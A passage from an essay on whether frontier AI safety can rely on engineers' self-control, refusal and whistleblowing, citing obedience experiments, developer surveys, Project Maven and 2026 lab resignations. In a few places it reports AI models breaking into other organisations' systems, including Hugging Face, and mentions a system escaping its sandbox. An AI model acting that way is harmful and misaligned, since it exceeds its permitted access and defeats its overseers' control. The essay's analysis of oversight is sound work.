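Two members of the same team followed this up in *On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017), with 600 students in Palermo randomly divided into six groups of 100. This time the experimenter said that his career mattered more to him than another person's safety. Of the students who only read a description, 86% predicted that they would refuse, but only 21% of those who met him refused. The gap had now appeared in a second country, although no independent team had found it. Part of it may come from the question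 itself, since asking people what they would do suggests that something is wrong.

The results from the other four groups help explain what moved people. When participants saw two actors posing as students refuse, 76% refused too. When the experimenter only mentioned that an earlier student had refused, 26% did, which is not reliably different from 21%. When he added that anyone who wrote the message would also have to attend a series of long meetings, 59% refused. One student who refused thought the research was useful and just didn't want to go to the meetings. It's a bit depressing that the meetings increased refusals more than the danger to fellow students did by itself.

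In an earlier experiment, described in *Defying unjust authority*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2010) told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to an actor posing as someone who kept failing a task. About 30% followed the commands, but most refused at some point. Stopping may be easier when you are insulting the victim yourself. AI developers are more like the students in Amsterdam in this respect, because the people they might endanger are elsewhere and may never come to harm. But engineers have more time to think, colleagues to consult and expert knowledge. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to behaviour at AI companies, but the gap between what people predicted and what they did is a good reason to discount anyone's assurance that they would refuse.

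### What software engineers do about their concerns

Software developers have a less flattering view of themselves. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 of them in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area in mid-2024. They asked what the developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms in their work, for example by creating a security feature that could help surveil citizens. Of the respondents, 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. Among those in social media, more than half said they would build it without significant objection. The sample was not random and the question was hypothetical, but if developers overestimate themselves as students do, fewer than 26% would actually resist.

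The best evidence on engineers who do object comes from *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns in 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. The study sought out people who had such concerns, so its results cannot show how common concerns or refusals are. Only one interviewee was working for a Big Tech company at the time. The accounts are useful mainly because they describe what happened after somebody spoke up.

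Engineers had the most success raising concerns when they had found a mistake that their employer also wanted to fix. One noticed an error in safety simulations for construction cranes. There had been several prominent crane accidents, so the company investigated quickly and found that somebody had entered the wrong data. The same engineer had much less success when a client asked for software that would round off property coordinates, which would wrongly deny some owners insurance. He suggested marking borderline cases for further checking. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Another engineer, at a payday lender, felt unable to raise his concern at all, because he objected to the whole business and would have been asking the founders to close it.

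Refusal sometimes worked. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would put patients at risk told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he was not going to do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another engineer heard that a client had cancelled a project after he resigned from it. In other cases, the employer hired a replacement.

Whether engineers felt able to act depended a lot on their private circumstances. It was easier for those who had savings, no dependants, or parents they could move in with. One engineer had received life insurance money after his father died and no longer needed the pay. Others had families to feed or held H-1B visas, which require people who lose their job to find another quickly or leave the US. Some found it harder to object because their boss was friendly. A company that relies on its engineers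 to refuse unsafe work therefore also relies, unknowingly, on their finances and immigration status.

Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers mostly lacked the power to resolve their concerns, which complicates any argument only about self-control. The engineer who objected to the insurance software had plenty of courage, and more would not have changed the software, because the client and his manager could overrule him. Making it easier to object helps only if somebody has to deal with the objection.

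### Two hundred decisions

Even a very steady person becomes a weak safeguard if they have to hold firm often enough. If someone holds firm with probability *p* at each of *n* independent decisions, they hold firm every time with probability *p*ⁿ. Suppose an engineer must decide 200 times whether to report a bad result, and each time there is a 99% chance that she reports it. Her chance of reporting all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have even a 50% chance, she would need to be about 99.65% likely to report each one.

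If a second person is just as steady, judges independently, and can also stop the work, a step goes wrong only if both people give way. Each gives way with probability 0.01, so both do with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. Over 200 decisions, the chance that at least one of them holds firm every time is 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 98%, without either of them being any braver than before.

The improvement depends heavily on people giving way independently of one another, and shared pressure can prevent that. Suppose that 190 of the 200 decisions are easy and nobody ever gives way. The other ten fall just before a launch, when everyone in the company is tired and wants to ship, and each insider gives way 20% of the time. An insider still gives way at two decisions in 200 on average, so the 99% figure has not changed, but two insiders are now more likely to give way together. At each of the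 ten hard decisions, both give way with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the chance that they never give way at the same decision is 0.96¹⁰, about 66%. Adding an outsider who has no interest in the launch and gives way 1% of the time improves the odds more than adding two more insiders.

| People checking the ten hard decisions | Chance that at least one holds firm every time |
|---|---|
| One insider | 11% |
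| Two insiders | 66% |
| Three insiders | 92% |
| One insider and one outsider | 98% |

The table makes the insiders look too reliable, because it assumes that they ignore each other's decisions. In Palermo, refusals rose from 21% to 76% when participants had watched two others refuse. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also cite two versions of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which participants believed that they were giving a stranger electric shocks. After watching someone go to the maximum voltage, 92% did the same, while 90% refused after watching others rebel. Likewise, a second tester who sees that the first has signed is no longer judging independently. The company can reduce the problem by having both testers record their conclusions before they talk.

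The numbers are only illustrative, and real lapses vary in seriousness. If only one lapse in 20 did any damage, because other safeguards caught the rest, a single engineer would have about a 90% chance of making 200 decisions without causing damage. Extra checks also cause delays. If each checker wrongly stops 2% of safe steps, two checkers will cause nearly eight needless delays in 200 safe steps, compared with four for one checker. The added delays may be justified for a model that could help attack hospitals, but not for a change to a menu.

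### Firefighters, doctors and trained character

Society relies on firefighters to enter burning buildings and on doctors to treat patients with dangerous infections. That may be a reason to expect well-paid engineers to accept a much smaller risk, but fire services also do a lot to make courage easier. Firefighters train for the danger and go in as a crew, and a commander can order them out. Their colleagues would think less of them if they hung back, and they have no financial stake in letting a house burn down. An engineer who stops a launch, however, may annoy the colleagues whose respect she wants. Hospitals trust nurses but still have two of them check certain dangerous drugs.

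The comparison does show that people can meet heavy demands if an institution prepares and supports them. AI companies could adopt some of the same preparation and support. One participant told Widder and colleagues about an employer whose policy let anyone decline to work on software for military use. An engineer there who objected to a military project could cite the policy and ask for different work.

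Engineers might also learn to be steadier, as Griffin, Green and Welie (2024) argue in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers* after interviewing 40 developers. They draw on virtue ethics, which treats good judgement as a habit that people acquire through deliberate practice, reflection and the company of others who care about it. Of the 37 developers they asked, 27 had been unsure of the right thing to do with a dataset or model at some point in the previous five years. Cases in which a developer knew what was right but could not do it were less common. Much of what developers lack may therefore be judgement, which is easier to teach than resistance to temptation.

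The Palermo experiment provides some direct evidence that practice helps people refuse. In the last of the six groups, a professor first asked each student to testify falsely against a colleague. Almost all refused, and 42% of those who did also refused the experimenter's own request, twice the usual rate. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo excluded the five students who had agreed to lie, but including them would lower the figure only to 40%. However, the second request came minutes after the first, so the result doesn't show whether the effect would last through a career of several decades.

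The 13% figure assumes that everyone gives way equally often, but the odds also depend on character. If nine engineers in ten never give way and the tenth does so 10% of the time, engineers still hold firm in 99% of decisions on average, yet one picked at random has about a 90% chance of getting through all 200. Choosing the right people would then matter more than adding checks, though they are hard to identify. Students in Palermo who refused scored only about a third of a standard deviation lower on a scale of authoritarian attitudes, so the two groups overlapped far too much for the scale to be a useful hiring test. The company also does the hiring, and a manager who wants fast launches may come to prefer engineers who give way.

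Telling people to be good has not achieved much. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, reviewed 21 sets of ethical guidelines and concluded that they mostly had no effect on decisions, partly because nobody enforced them. None of the developers Griffin and colleagues interviewed had consulted an ethics code about a dilemma or said they would, and nine said they had nowhere to go for help. Their field rewarded profit and prestige and gave them little time for reflection. Training character in those conditions would require changes to pay, workload and access to advice, which only institutions can make.

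### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when a new satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm. He doubted that a real attack would begin with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles. A rule requiring him to report every warning as genuine could have helped start a nuclear war.

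This is about the strongest case for relying on individual restraint. A person on the spot recognised a failure that the system's designers had not anticipated, which should concern anyone who wants to replace human judgement with procedures.

The Petrov case is weaker evidence that institutions can rely on self-control. Petrov was under terrible pressure and might have faced punishment for getting it wrong, but he had nothing to gain from a war. He also had to make the decision once, not 200 times over several years. He later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack, so the outcome may have depended on who was on duty. He also had an independent check, because radar was unlikely to make the same mistake as satellites looking at clouds. It makes sense to keep someone like Petrov in the command centre, but also to build independent checks such as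 radar.

### Whether the argument proves too much

Institutional design also depends on self-control, because executives have to approve rules that will cost them money and legislators have to pass laws that powerful companies dislike. If it is unreasonable to rely on engineers' self-control, it may be equally unreasonable to rely on that of executives and legislators. The argument against relying on individual restraint would then rule out institutional design too.

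People who make rules have some advantages over individual engineers. They can act before the temptation arrives, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. An executive also gives up less under a law that binds every developer than by holding back alone. And rule-makers may have to resist temptation less often. Someone who resists 95% of the time and faces ten hard decisions has about a 60% chance of getting through all of them, compared with 13% for an engineer who resists 99% of the time but faces 200. However, a rule-maker's lapse can do much more damage, because it can weaken a safeguard for everyone.

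These advantages disappear if the people who made a rule can waive it whenever it becomes hard to follow. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, and the company may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system. Its executives therefore face much the same temptation as engineers at each major release, with more money at stake. They sometimes hold back, as they did in August 2026, but a framework of this kind mainly shifts the need for self-control from engineers to executives.

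The objection therefore holds against rules that can be dropped at will by the people bound by them, but it is much less convincing against rules that are hard to change quickly. For example, a company could let its executives loosen a safety requirement only for models whose training has not begun. The executives could still make a bad decision, but they could not loosen the requirement to save a launch planned for the following week.

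## Refusing to do the work

When executives loosen a rule to save a launch, they still need engineers to carry out the decision, and an engineer may refuse. Conscientious objection is open refusal, on moral grounds, to take part in an expected task. The best-known objectors refused to fight. When Britain introduced conscription in 1916, it let men apply to a tribunal for exemption on grounds of conscience. Tribunals often required the men they exempted to do other work. In *Gillette v. United States* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could exempt men who opposed all war without exempting those who opposed only the war in Vietnam. AI engineers who object are often more like the men who opposed one war, because they accept most of what their company does but object to a particular model, customer or shortcut.

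Suppose a manager tells an engineer to remove a safeguard from a model before launch. She is a conscientious objector if she says she won't do it, explains why and offers to do something else. If she resigns, she gives up the whole job, and she may never say why. If she signs a petition, she asks the company to change its mind but carries on working. If she goes on strike, she and her colleagues stop work together until they or the employer give way. If she blows the whistle, she tells someone who may be able to act, which she can do without refusing any work.

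She could also pretend to remove the safeguard but leave it in. That is sabotage, even if her motives are excellent and it seems the safest choice for outsiders. Testers and managers rely on knowing what a model contains, and if well-meaning engineers secretly altered models, nobody could trust the test results.

### Integrity and complicity

One justification for refusing is integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and someone who drops them whenever an employer asks loses something important. This is a good reason to tolerate objectors, but it doesn't show that they make anyone safer. An engineer who sincerely believes safety tests are a waste of time could refuse to run them with as much integrity as a colleague who refuses to skip them.

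The other main justification is that people should not be complicit in harm, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. This justification depends on what the work does to others, so it doesn't support the engineer who refuses to run tests. It does help with the problem of many hands. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. Kutz argues that each crew member is still accountable, because each intentionally joined in the group's action.

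This account fits AI projects less well. The crews over Dresden meant to destroy the city, whereas engineers who release a dangerous model usually hope that nobody will get hurt. It is also unclear who counts as complicit. An engineer who weakens a safeguard contributes more directly than one who maintains the payroll software, but the company needs both.

### George the chemist

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which refusing seems to make things worse. George has a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. He has poor health and small children, and the family is strained because his wife has to work to support them. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says that if George declines, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will probably pursue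 the research with more zeal.

Williams was attacking utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. A utilitarian would apparently tell George to accept, since his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this was the wrong answer, and he was also troubled by how easily utilitarians reach it. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what other people do. If George must abandon his deepest convictions whenever somebody else's plans change which act has the best consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions in any serious sense.

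A utilitarian can reply that the victims of the weapons will not care about George's integrity. But George knows who will take his place and how that person will behave, which few engineers know. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge, began teaching ethics after giving his students a talk in 2015, on the day of a careers fair, that partly covered how to answer the argument that someone else will do the work if you don't. In the contents list of his course notes, *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), Chiodo words the argument more accurately, saying that someone else "*might* (or might not)" do it.

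Jonathan Glover criticized the excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. People who use it sometimes mean that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the village goes just as hungry. Glover concludes that when 100 such acts add up to a noticeable harm, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it.

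At other times people mean that somebody else would do the same thing. Glover was more sympathetic to this version, and thought that a person who refused only to avoid personal involvement in wrongdoing could be too concerned with their own virtue. But he also considered side effects, such as the example a refusal sets for others who are wavering.

### What a refusal changes

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the work that a person refuses. It involves several things that are easy to run together, and a short formula helps to separate them:

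*V* = (1 − *r*)*N* + *r*(*D* + *K* − *C*)

*V* is the harm that a refusal prevents. The company gets the work done anyway with probability *r*, and *N* is the harm prevented if the work doesn't get done. Even if the work goes ahead, the refusal may prevent some harm by delaying it (*D*), which gives outsiders time to prepare, and by depriving the company of the engineer's skill (*K*), if the replacement builds something less capable. The refusal adds harm if the replacement takes less care (*C*). Anyone who says refusing makes no difference is assuming that *r* is 1 and the other effects cancel out. In George's case *r* is also 1, but the rival's zeal makes *K* negative, so his refusal does harm.

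Imagine that 300 engineers are working on a model whose planned release would cause an average of 1,000 serious injuries, perhaps by helping attackers shut down hospitals. One engineer refuses to continue, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping the release. If the release goes ahead, the company takes three months to replace her. The project loses 1/300 of its labour for that time, so it falls behind by about 0.01 months, or seven hours. If hospitals can use each month of delay to prevent 50 injuries, *D* is 0.5. Suppose the replacement is less skilled, which prevents another 0.5 injuries, but also less careful, which causes three. The result is 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 3), or about −1, so her refusal leads to about one extra injury. If the replacement were as careful as she is, refusing would prevent about two.

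Now suppose 30 engineers refuse together. The company loses a tenth of the project's staff and needs six months to replace them, so the release slips by 0.6 months. The effects of skill and care grow in proportion. Executives are also much more likely to reconsider, with an assumed chance of 10%.

| | One engineer | Thirty together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the release (1 − *r*) | 0.1% | 10% |
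| Injuries prevented by delay (*D*) | 0.5 | 30 |
| Injuries prevented by lost skill (*K*) | 0.5 | 15 |
| Injuries caused by less careful replacements (*C*) | 3 | 90 |
| Overall injuries prevented (*V*) | −1 | 60 |

The same engineers, with the same careless replacements, go from doing slight harm to preventing about 60 injuries. All the figures are invented, and the group's result depends heavily on its 10% chance of stopping the release. If that chance were below about 4%, the careless replacements would cause more injuries than the group's refusal prevented.

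An engineer who tries this calculation on herself should be suspicious of her estimate of *C*. The students in Amsterdam and Palermo expected to be braver than other students turned out to be, and engineers may similarly overestimate how much more careful they are than whoever would replace them. That mistake would also help them justify keeping a well-paid job. Williams thought George had reasons to refuse that even an accurate calculation would leave out.

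### What doctors and other workers may refuse

Medicine has some of the most developed rules for objectors. Under Britain's Abortion Act 1967, nobody has to participate in an abortion to which they have a conscientious objection, except to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising staff caring for abortion patients, because it held that participating means hands-on work. An AI company would need a similar boundary. An engineer who removes a safeguard is plainly taking part in a model's release, but it is less clear whether someone who keeps the chips running is also taking part.

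Critics complain that patients are harmed when doctors refuse treatment on grounds of conscience. The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2006 that people who will not provide legal and beneficial care should not be doctors. In Italy, where most gynaecologists object to performing abortions, some women have to travel to find one who will. This criticism is weaker against an engineer who refuses to release a product, because customers can usually wait. It is much stronger against a safety tester who stops testing a model because she disapproves of the project, since the release may go ahead with less testing.

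Labour law also protects some refusals, mainly those made for the worker's own safety. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor after a colleague fell through it and died. The US Supreme Court upheld a regulation that protects employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time to go through normal channels. In Canada, workers under federal labour law may also refuse a task that endangers another employee.

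British law goes further by protecting employees who take appropriate steps to shield "other persons" from serious and imminent danger. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken he considered unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" could include the public. An AI engineer in London could try the same argument. She would have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was imminent, which is difficult if the danger is that a model might help an unknown attacker next year.

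### Engineering codes

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires engineers to hold public safety paramount. They may not sign plans that fail to meet engineering standards, and if an employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. This duty to refuse works best where standards are well established, as they are for bridges, and where engineers need a licence that they could lose. Frontier AI developers have no equally established standard for a safe training run, and most of their engineers have no licence.

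Members of IEEE, the largest association of electrical engineers, promise to promptly disclose any factors that might endanger the public, and not to retaliate against people who report violations. The 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) comes closest to addressing AI. It says that systems whose future risks nobody can reliably predict should be reassessed frequently or not deployed. An engineer could reasonably cite that passage to a manager who wants to skip a test. But neither association can give her another job if the manager fires her, and AI companies have not signed the codes.

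### A conscience clause for AI engineers

A useful clause would let an engineer decline, in writing, a specific task that she reasonably believes would expose people outside the company to serious harm. The company would have to offer her other work at the same pay. In return, she would hand over her work honestly and explain what she knows about the danger. She could not use the clause to refuse to help in an emergency, such as when a system has escaped its sandbox and must be shut down, or to avoid reporting bad results.

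A clause like this would still have a serious weakness. If everyone who worried about a project moved off it, the company could finish it with people who didn't worry, and *C* would grow. Medical clauses don't need to solve this problem, because they exist mostly to protect the doctor's conscience. A clause meant to protect the public should also require someone with no stake in the launch to investigate the objection before the company reassigns the task. Several objections to the same task could trigger an automatic pause.

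If the company does nothing, the refused work will probably fall to colleagues, who may resent it. It would be fairer for the company to hire extra staff and accept some delay, since it created the task and profits from the launch. A large developer can easily move one engineer out of 300 to other work, but a start-up with six engineers may have no other work to offer. US law already sets a limit of this kind on accommodating religious employees. In *Groff v. DeJoy* (2023), the Supreme Court held that an employer must accommodate their religious practices unless doing so would impose a substantial burden on the business.

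### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with machine learning, in a programme called Project Maven. The following year over 4,000 employees asked the company in a signed letter to cancel the work and promise never to build warfare technology, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

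Most of those who signed petitioned without refusing any work of their own. But Bloomberg reported in the same month that nine engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military contracts, and that managers had postponed it. The engineers could do this because the company needed their particular skills and their colleagues supported them.

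Employees often win less than they first seem to. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which workers, campaigners and others challenged AI systems or the people responsible for them. They credit employee protests with halting Google's Maven work, but find that success across the cases was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. In terms of the formula, the protesters greatly reduced the chance that Google would do the work, but the chance that somebody would do it stayed close to 1.

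In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging both companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said respected such limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the matter. Gizmodo reported in *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related Resignation at OpenAI* that she left on good terms and publicly expressed "deep respect" for the team.

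### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Maven may exaggerate how often ethical objections stop a project, because protests get more news coverage than routine cancellations. In *To Build or Not to Build*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) also looked for less visible cases. They started with 91 abandoned systems from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the decisions to abandon a system, but 85% of the systems were already in use when their owners dropped them, often after a scandal.

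They then surveyed practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should have stopped. Ethical concerns were a factor in only three of the 17 cases. Problems in development, such as poor data or weak performance, came up in 14. Resource shortages came up in nine, as did organisational matters such as changing priorities. Few practitioners knew of any formal process for deciding whether to build a system at all.

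We cannot judge from seventeen cases supplied by volunteers how often companies listen to objectors, and none of these projects was much like training a frontier model. Still, the contrast between the two samples suggests that ethics matters most once the public is angry. An engineer who wants to stop a project before then may do better to show that it will fail or cost too much. The employer of the engineer who reported the crane simulation error, for example, had its own reasons to fix it. An engineer who objects because a model works too well cannot honestly make this kind of argument.

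Abandoned systems are also often revived. Chappidi and Singh excluded many incidents because the owner had only suspended the system, moved it elsewhere or reintroduced it after a small change. Several practitioners expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff. Someone who has persuaded an organisation to abandon a system may therefore have to persuade it again, perhaps after the colleagues who backed her have left.

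### The resignations of 2026

Most of the prominent refusals at AI companies in 2026 were resignations. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week in February. One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, published a two-page letter with footnotes.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached far more people. He had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would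 have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Like Daniel Kokotajlo, he made his warning more believable by accepting a financial loss.

Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to do so later. He therefore objected to the whole enterprise, and a conscience clause letting him swap tasks would not have helped him.

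His post had over 115 million views within about a day, but it is hard to know how much of that attention was due to his resignation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023, and attributes the greater attention this time to reach and political timing. An engineer considering resigning to alert the public can't count on either.

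David Robinson's departure from OpenAI is closer to a tester's refusal to sign. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay published on 3 October, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. The company still needs somebody to write the next report. If his successor has fewer doubts, outsiders may have gained a public warning but lost a careful reader of test results, and whether that leaves them better off depends on who acts on the warning.

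### Leaving or staying

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped make modern AI possible, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers at those companies (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that insiders have more information and resources than the public, but argues that their safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says he played down the risks of his own research for years because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved.

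Bengio also rejects the argument that a company must go on because a rival would otherwise build such systems first, since he thinks no company or country is ready to build them safely. This only partly answers the replaceability argument for companies, because it could still matter which developer is least careless even if all are unprepared. Bengio is also recruiting, as the letter openly admits. He founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI, and says it lacks time and people. This gives him an interest in the outcome, but it also gives researchers who take his advice somewhere else to work.

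The case for staying is strongest for people whose work directly reduces the danger. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains why he took a job shaping the character of Anthropic's models, even though he thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He argues that someone has to learn how to make powerful systems safe, and that a pause would be valuable partly because it would give that research more time. Companies can also do things that outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger from inside. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he does not regard that as decisive, because a person can do good work inside a harmful organisation.

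Carlsmith takes seriously the objections that his colleagues might gradually change his views and that outsiders might read his presence as an endorsement. He negotiated the right to publish without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there. When a commenter objected that equity would give him a reason to play down risks, he agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept the equity for now, partly to donate some of it. He says he would leave if he came to think that joining was a mistake. But he would be making that judgement after the job had had time to influence him, which is the trap Bengio describes.

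Another reply, from the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, is that one more safety researcher will hardly improve the odds. That may well be true, but it also weakens the case for leaving. If a researcher's work makes little difference, the company loses little when she leaves, and her departure will matter mainly if others join her or the public pays attention.

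Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team, shortly before Coxon resigned, to join METR and assess AI companies from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Working for an independent evaluator is a partial way out, because they can still apply some of their expertise to the problem without helping to build the next model. But METR depends on the companies for access, so it also needs cooperative people who have stayed inside them.

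Some of those people helped Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another team there, added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Their support made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a recent hire with a grievance. In July, according to Nolan, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, partly in response to such concerns. The companies' own models had by then broken into other organisations' systems, so the letter was probably not the main cause of the pauses. But the signatories could still refuse the next task, which Coxon could no longer do after he left.

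## Speaking out about danger

An engineer who refuses a task avoids taking part in it, but people outside the company may never learn why she refused unless someone tells them. Whistleblowing is when an insider discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. Internal whistleblowers stay within the organisation but bypass the people who would normally handle the problem, for example by going to a board member. External whistleblowers go to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public.

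Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further than a tester who reports a bad result to her manager as part of her job. According to his account, relayed by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he wrote a memo about protecting the company's model weights and secrets from spies, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and denied that his security concerns were the reason.

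Other internal warnings achieve nothing. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives, who cited The New York Times. Philosophers disagree about what employees in that position should do next.

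### When to speak

The American business ethicist Richard De George gave the best-known answer to when an employee may go public about a danger. He developed it around 1980 while thinking about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He thought going public needed a justification because it usually hurts the company and colleagues. In his view, an employee may do so if the company's product or policy threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has then tried the remaining internal routes, up to the board if necessary.

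De George set additional conditions for a duty to go public. The employee must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer. She must also have good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, with a chance of success that justifies the risk to herself. He concluded that Ford's engineers had to report safety problems to management but did not have to go public.

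In 1996 Michael Davis, a philosopher who writes about engineering, argued that this theory fits real whistleblowers badly. They tend to suffer serious harm for speaking out, they often prevent nothing, and some reveal wrongs that don't physically harm anyone. One of his examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened, but his testimony could not save the seven astronauts, who had already died.

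Davis thought people like Boisjoly speak up to avoid complicity. On his account, you must reveal what you know if you learned it through voluntary work for a legitimate organisation, you believe the organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and you believe your own work will contribute to the wrong unless you speak. Both beliefs must be justified and true, but the duty holds even if speaking won't stop the wrong.

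The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola base the duty to report wrongdoing on a person's job instead of their conscience. An organisation gives each office-holder certain powers for a purpose, and its members owe one another an account of how they use them. If someone uses their powers in a way that this purpose cannot justify, colleagues who know have a duty to report it. This duty is part of their own jobs, just as an accountant's job includes reporting missing money, though weightier duties can override it. The organisation must provide safe ways to report. Ceva and Bocchiola treat whistleblowing as part of an institutional arrangement, whereas De George and Davis treat it mainly as one person's decision.

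### An evaluator and a misleading report

Suppose a developer tests whether its new model can break into a copy of a hospital's network. In the standard test, the model has an hour and succeeds in one of 20 attempts. When an evaluator gives it ten hours, it succeeds in nine of 20. Her manager leaves the longer runs out of the safety report because he thinks few attackers would pay for so much computing time. The report concludes that hospitals face little added risk. The release is two weeks away.

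De George would have her take the results to her manager, then to whoever advises on the release, then to the board. If they all dismiss her and the danger is serious, he would permit her to go public. But she probably has no duty to, because the company holds the test logs, outsiders cannot easily check her claims, and she has little reason to expect the launch to stop. It is somewhat perverse that a company can weaken its employees' duty to speak out by controlling the evidence more tightly. Trying every internal route also takes time, and a slow committee could easily use up the two weeks.

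Davis's view is more demanding. Hospitals may rely on the report, and the engineer's testing makes it more credible. If omitting the longer runs is seriously wrong, her silence helps the company mislead the hospitals, so she must speak even if the launch will go ahead anyway. But on Davis's account, a payroll programmer who found the same results in a shared folder would have no duty to reveal them, because his work contributes almost nothing to the report. That is hard to accept, because the hospitals need the warning just as much either way.

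For Ceva and Bocchiola, her duty could arise as soon as the manager drops the longer runs. She would report the omission through a channel that the company should already have, and her colleagues would treat this as normal. But the manager may not have done anything wrong. Choosing realistic tests is part of his job, and honest people can disagree about how long an attacker would persist. If the company's safety framework requires staff to report the strongest result, he has plainly misused his position. If the company has made no such promise, a breach is much harder to identify, even though the hospitals are in the same danger.

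Ceva and Bocchiola still give the engineer the most useful advice at the start, since nobody should have to sacrifice themselves to get a test result recorded. Their view is less helpful once the board has listened to her and decided to launch anyway. De George's questions about evidence and success then matter more in practice, but the answers depend on whom she tells. A newspaper would need documents from her, while a regulator that can demand the logs needs only enough information to know what to ask for.

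### What is different about AI

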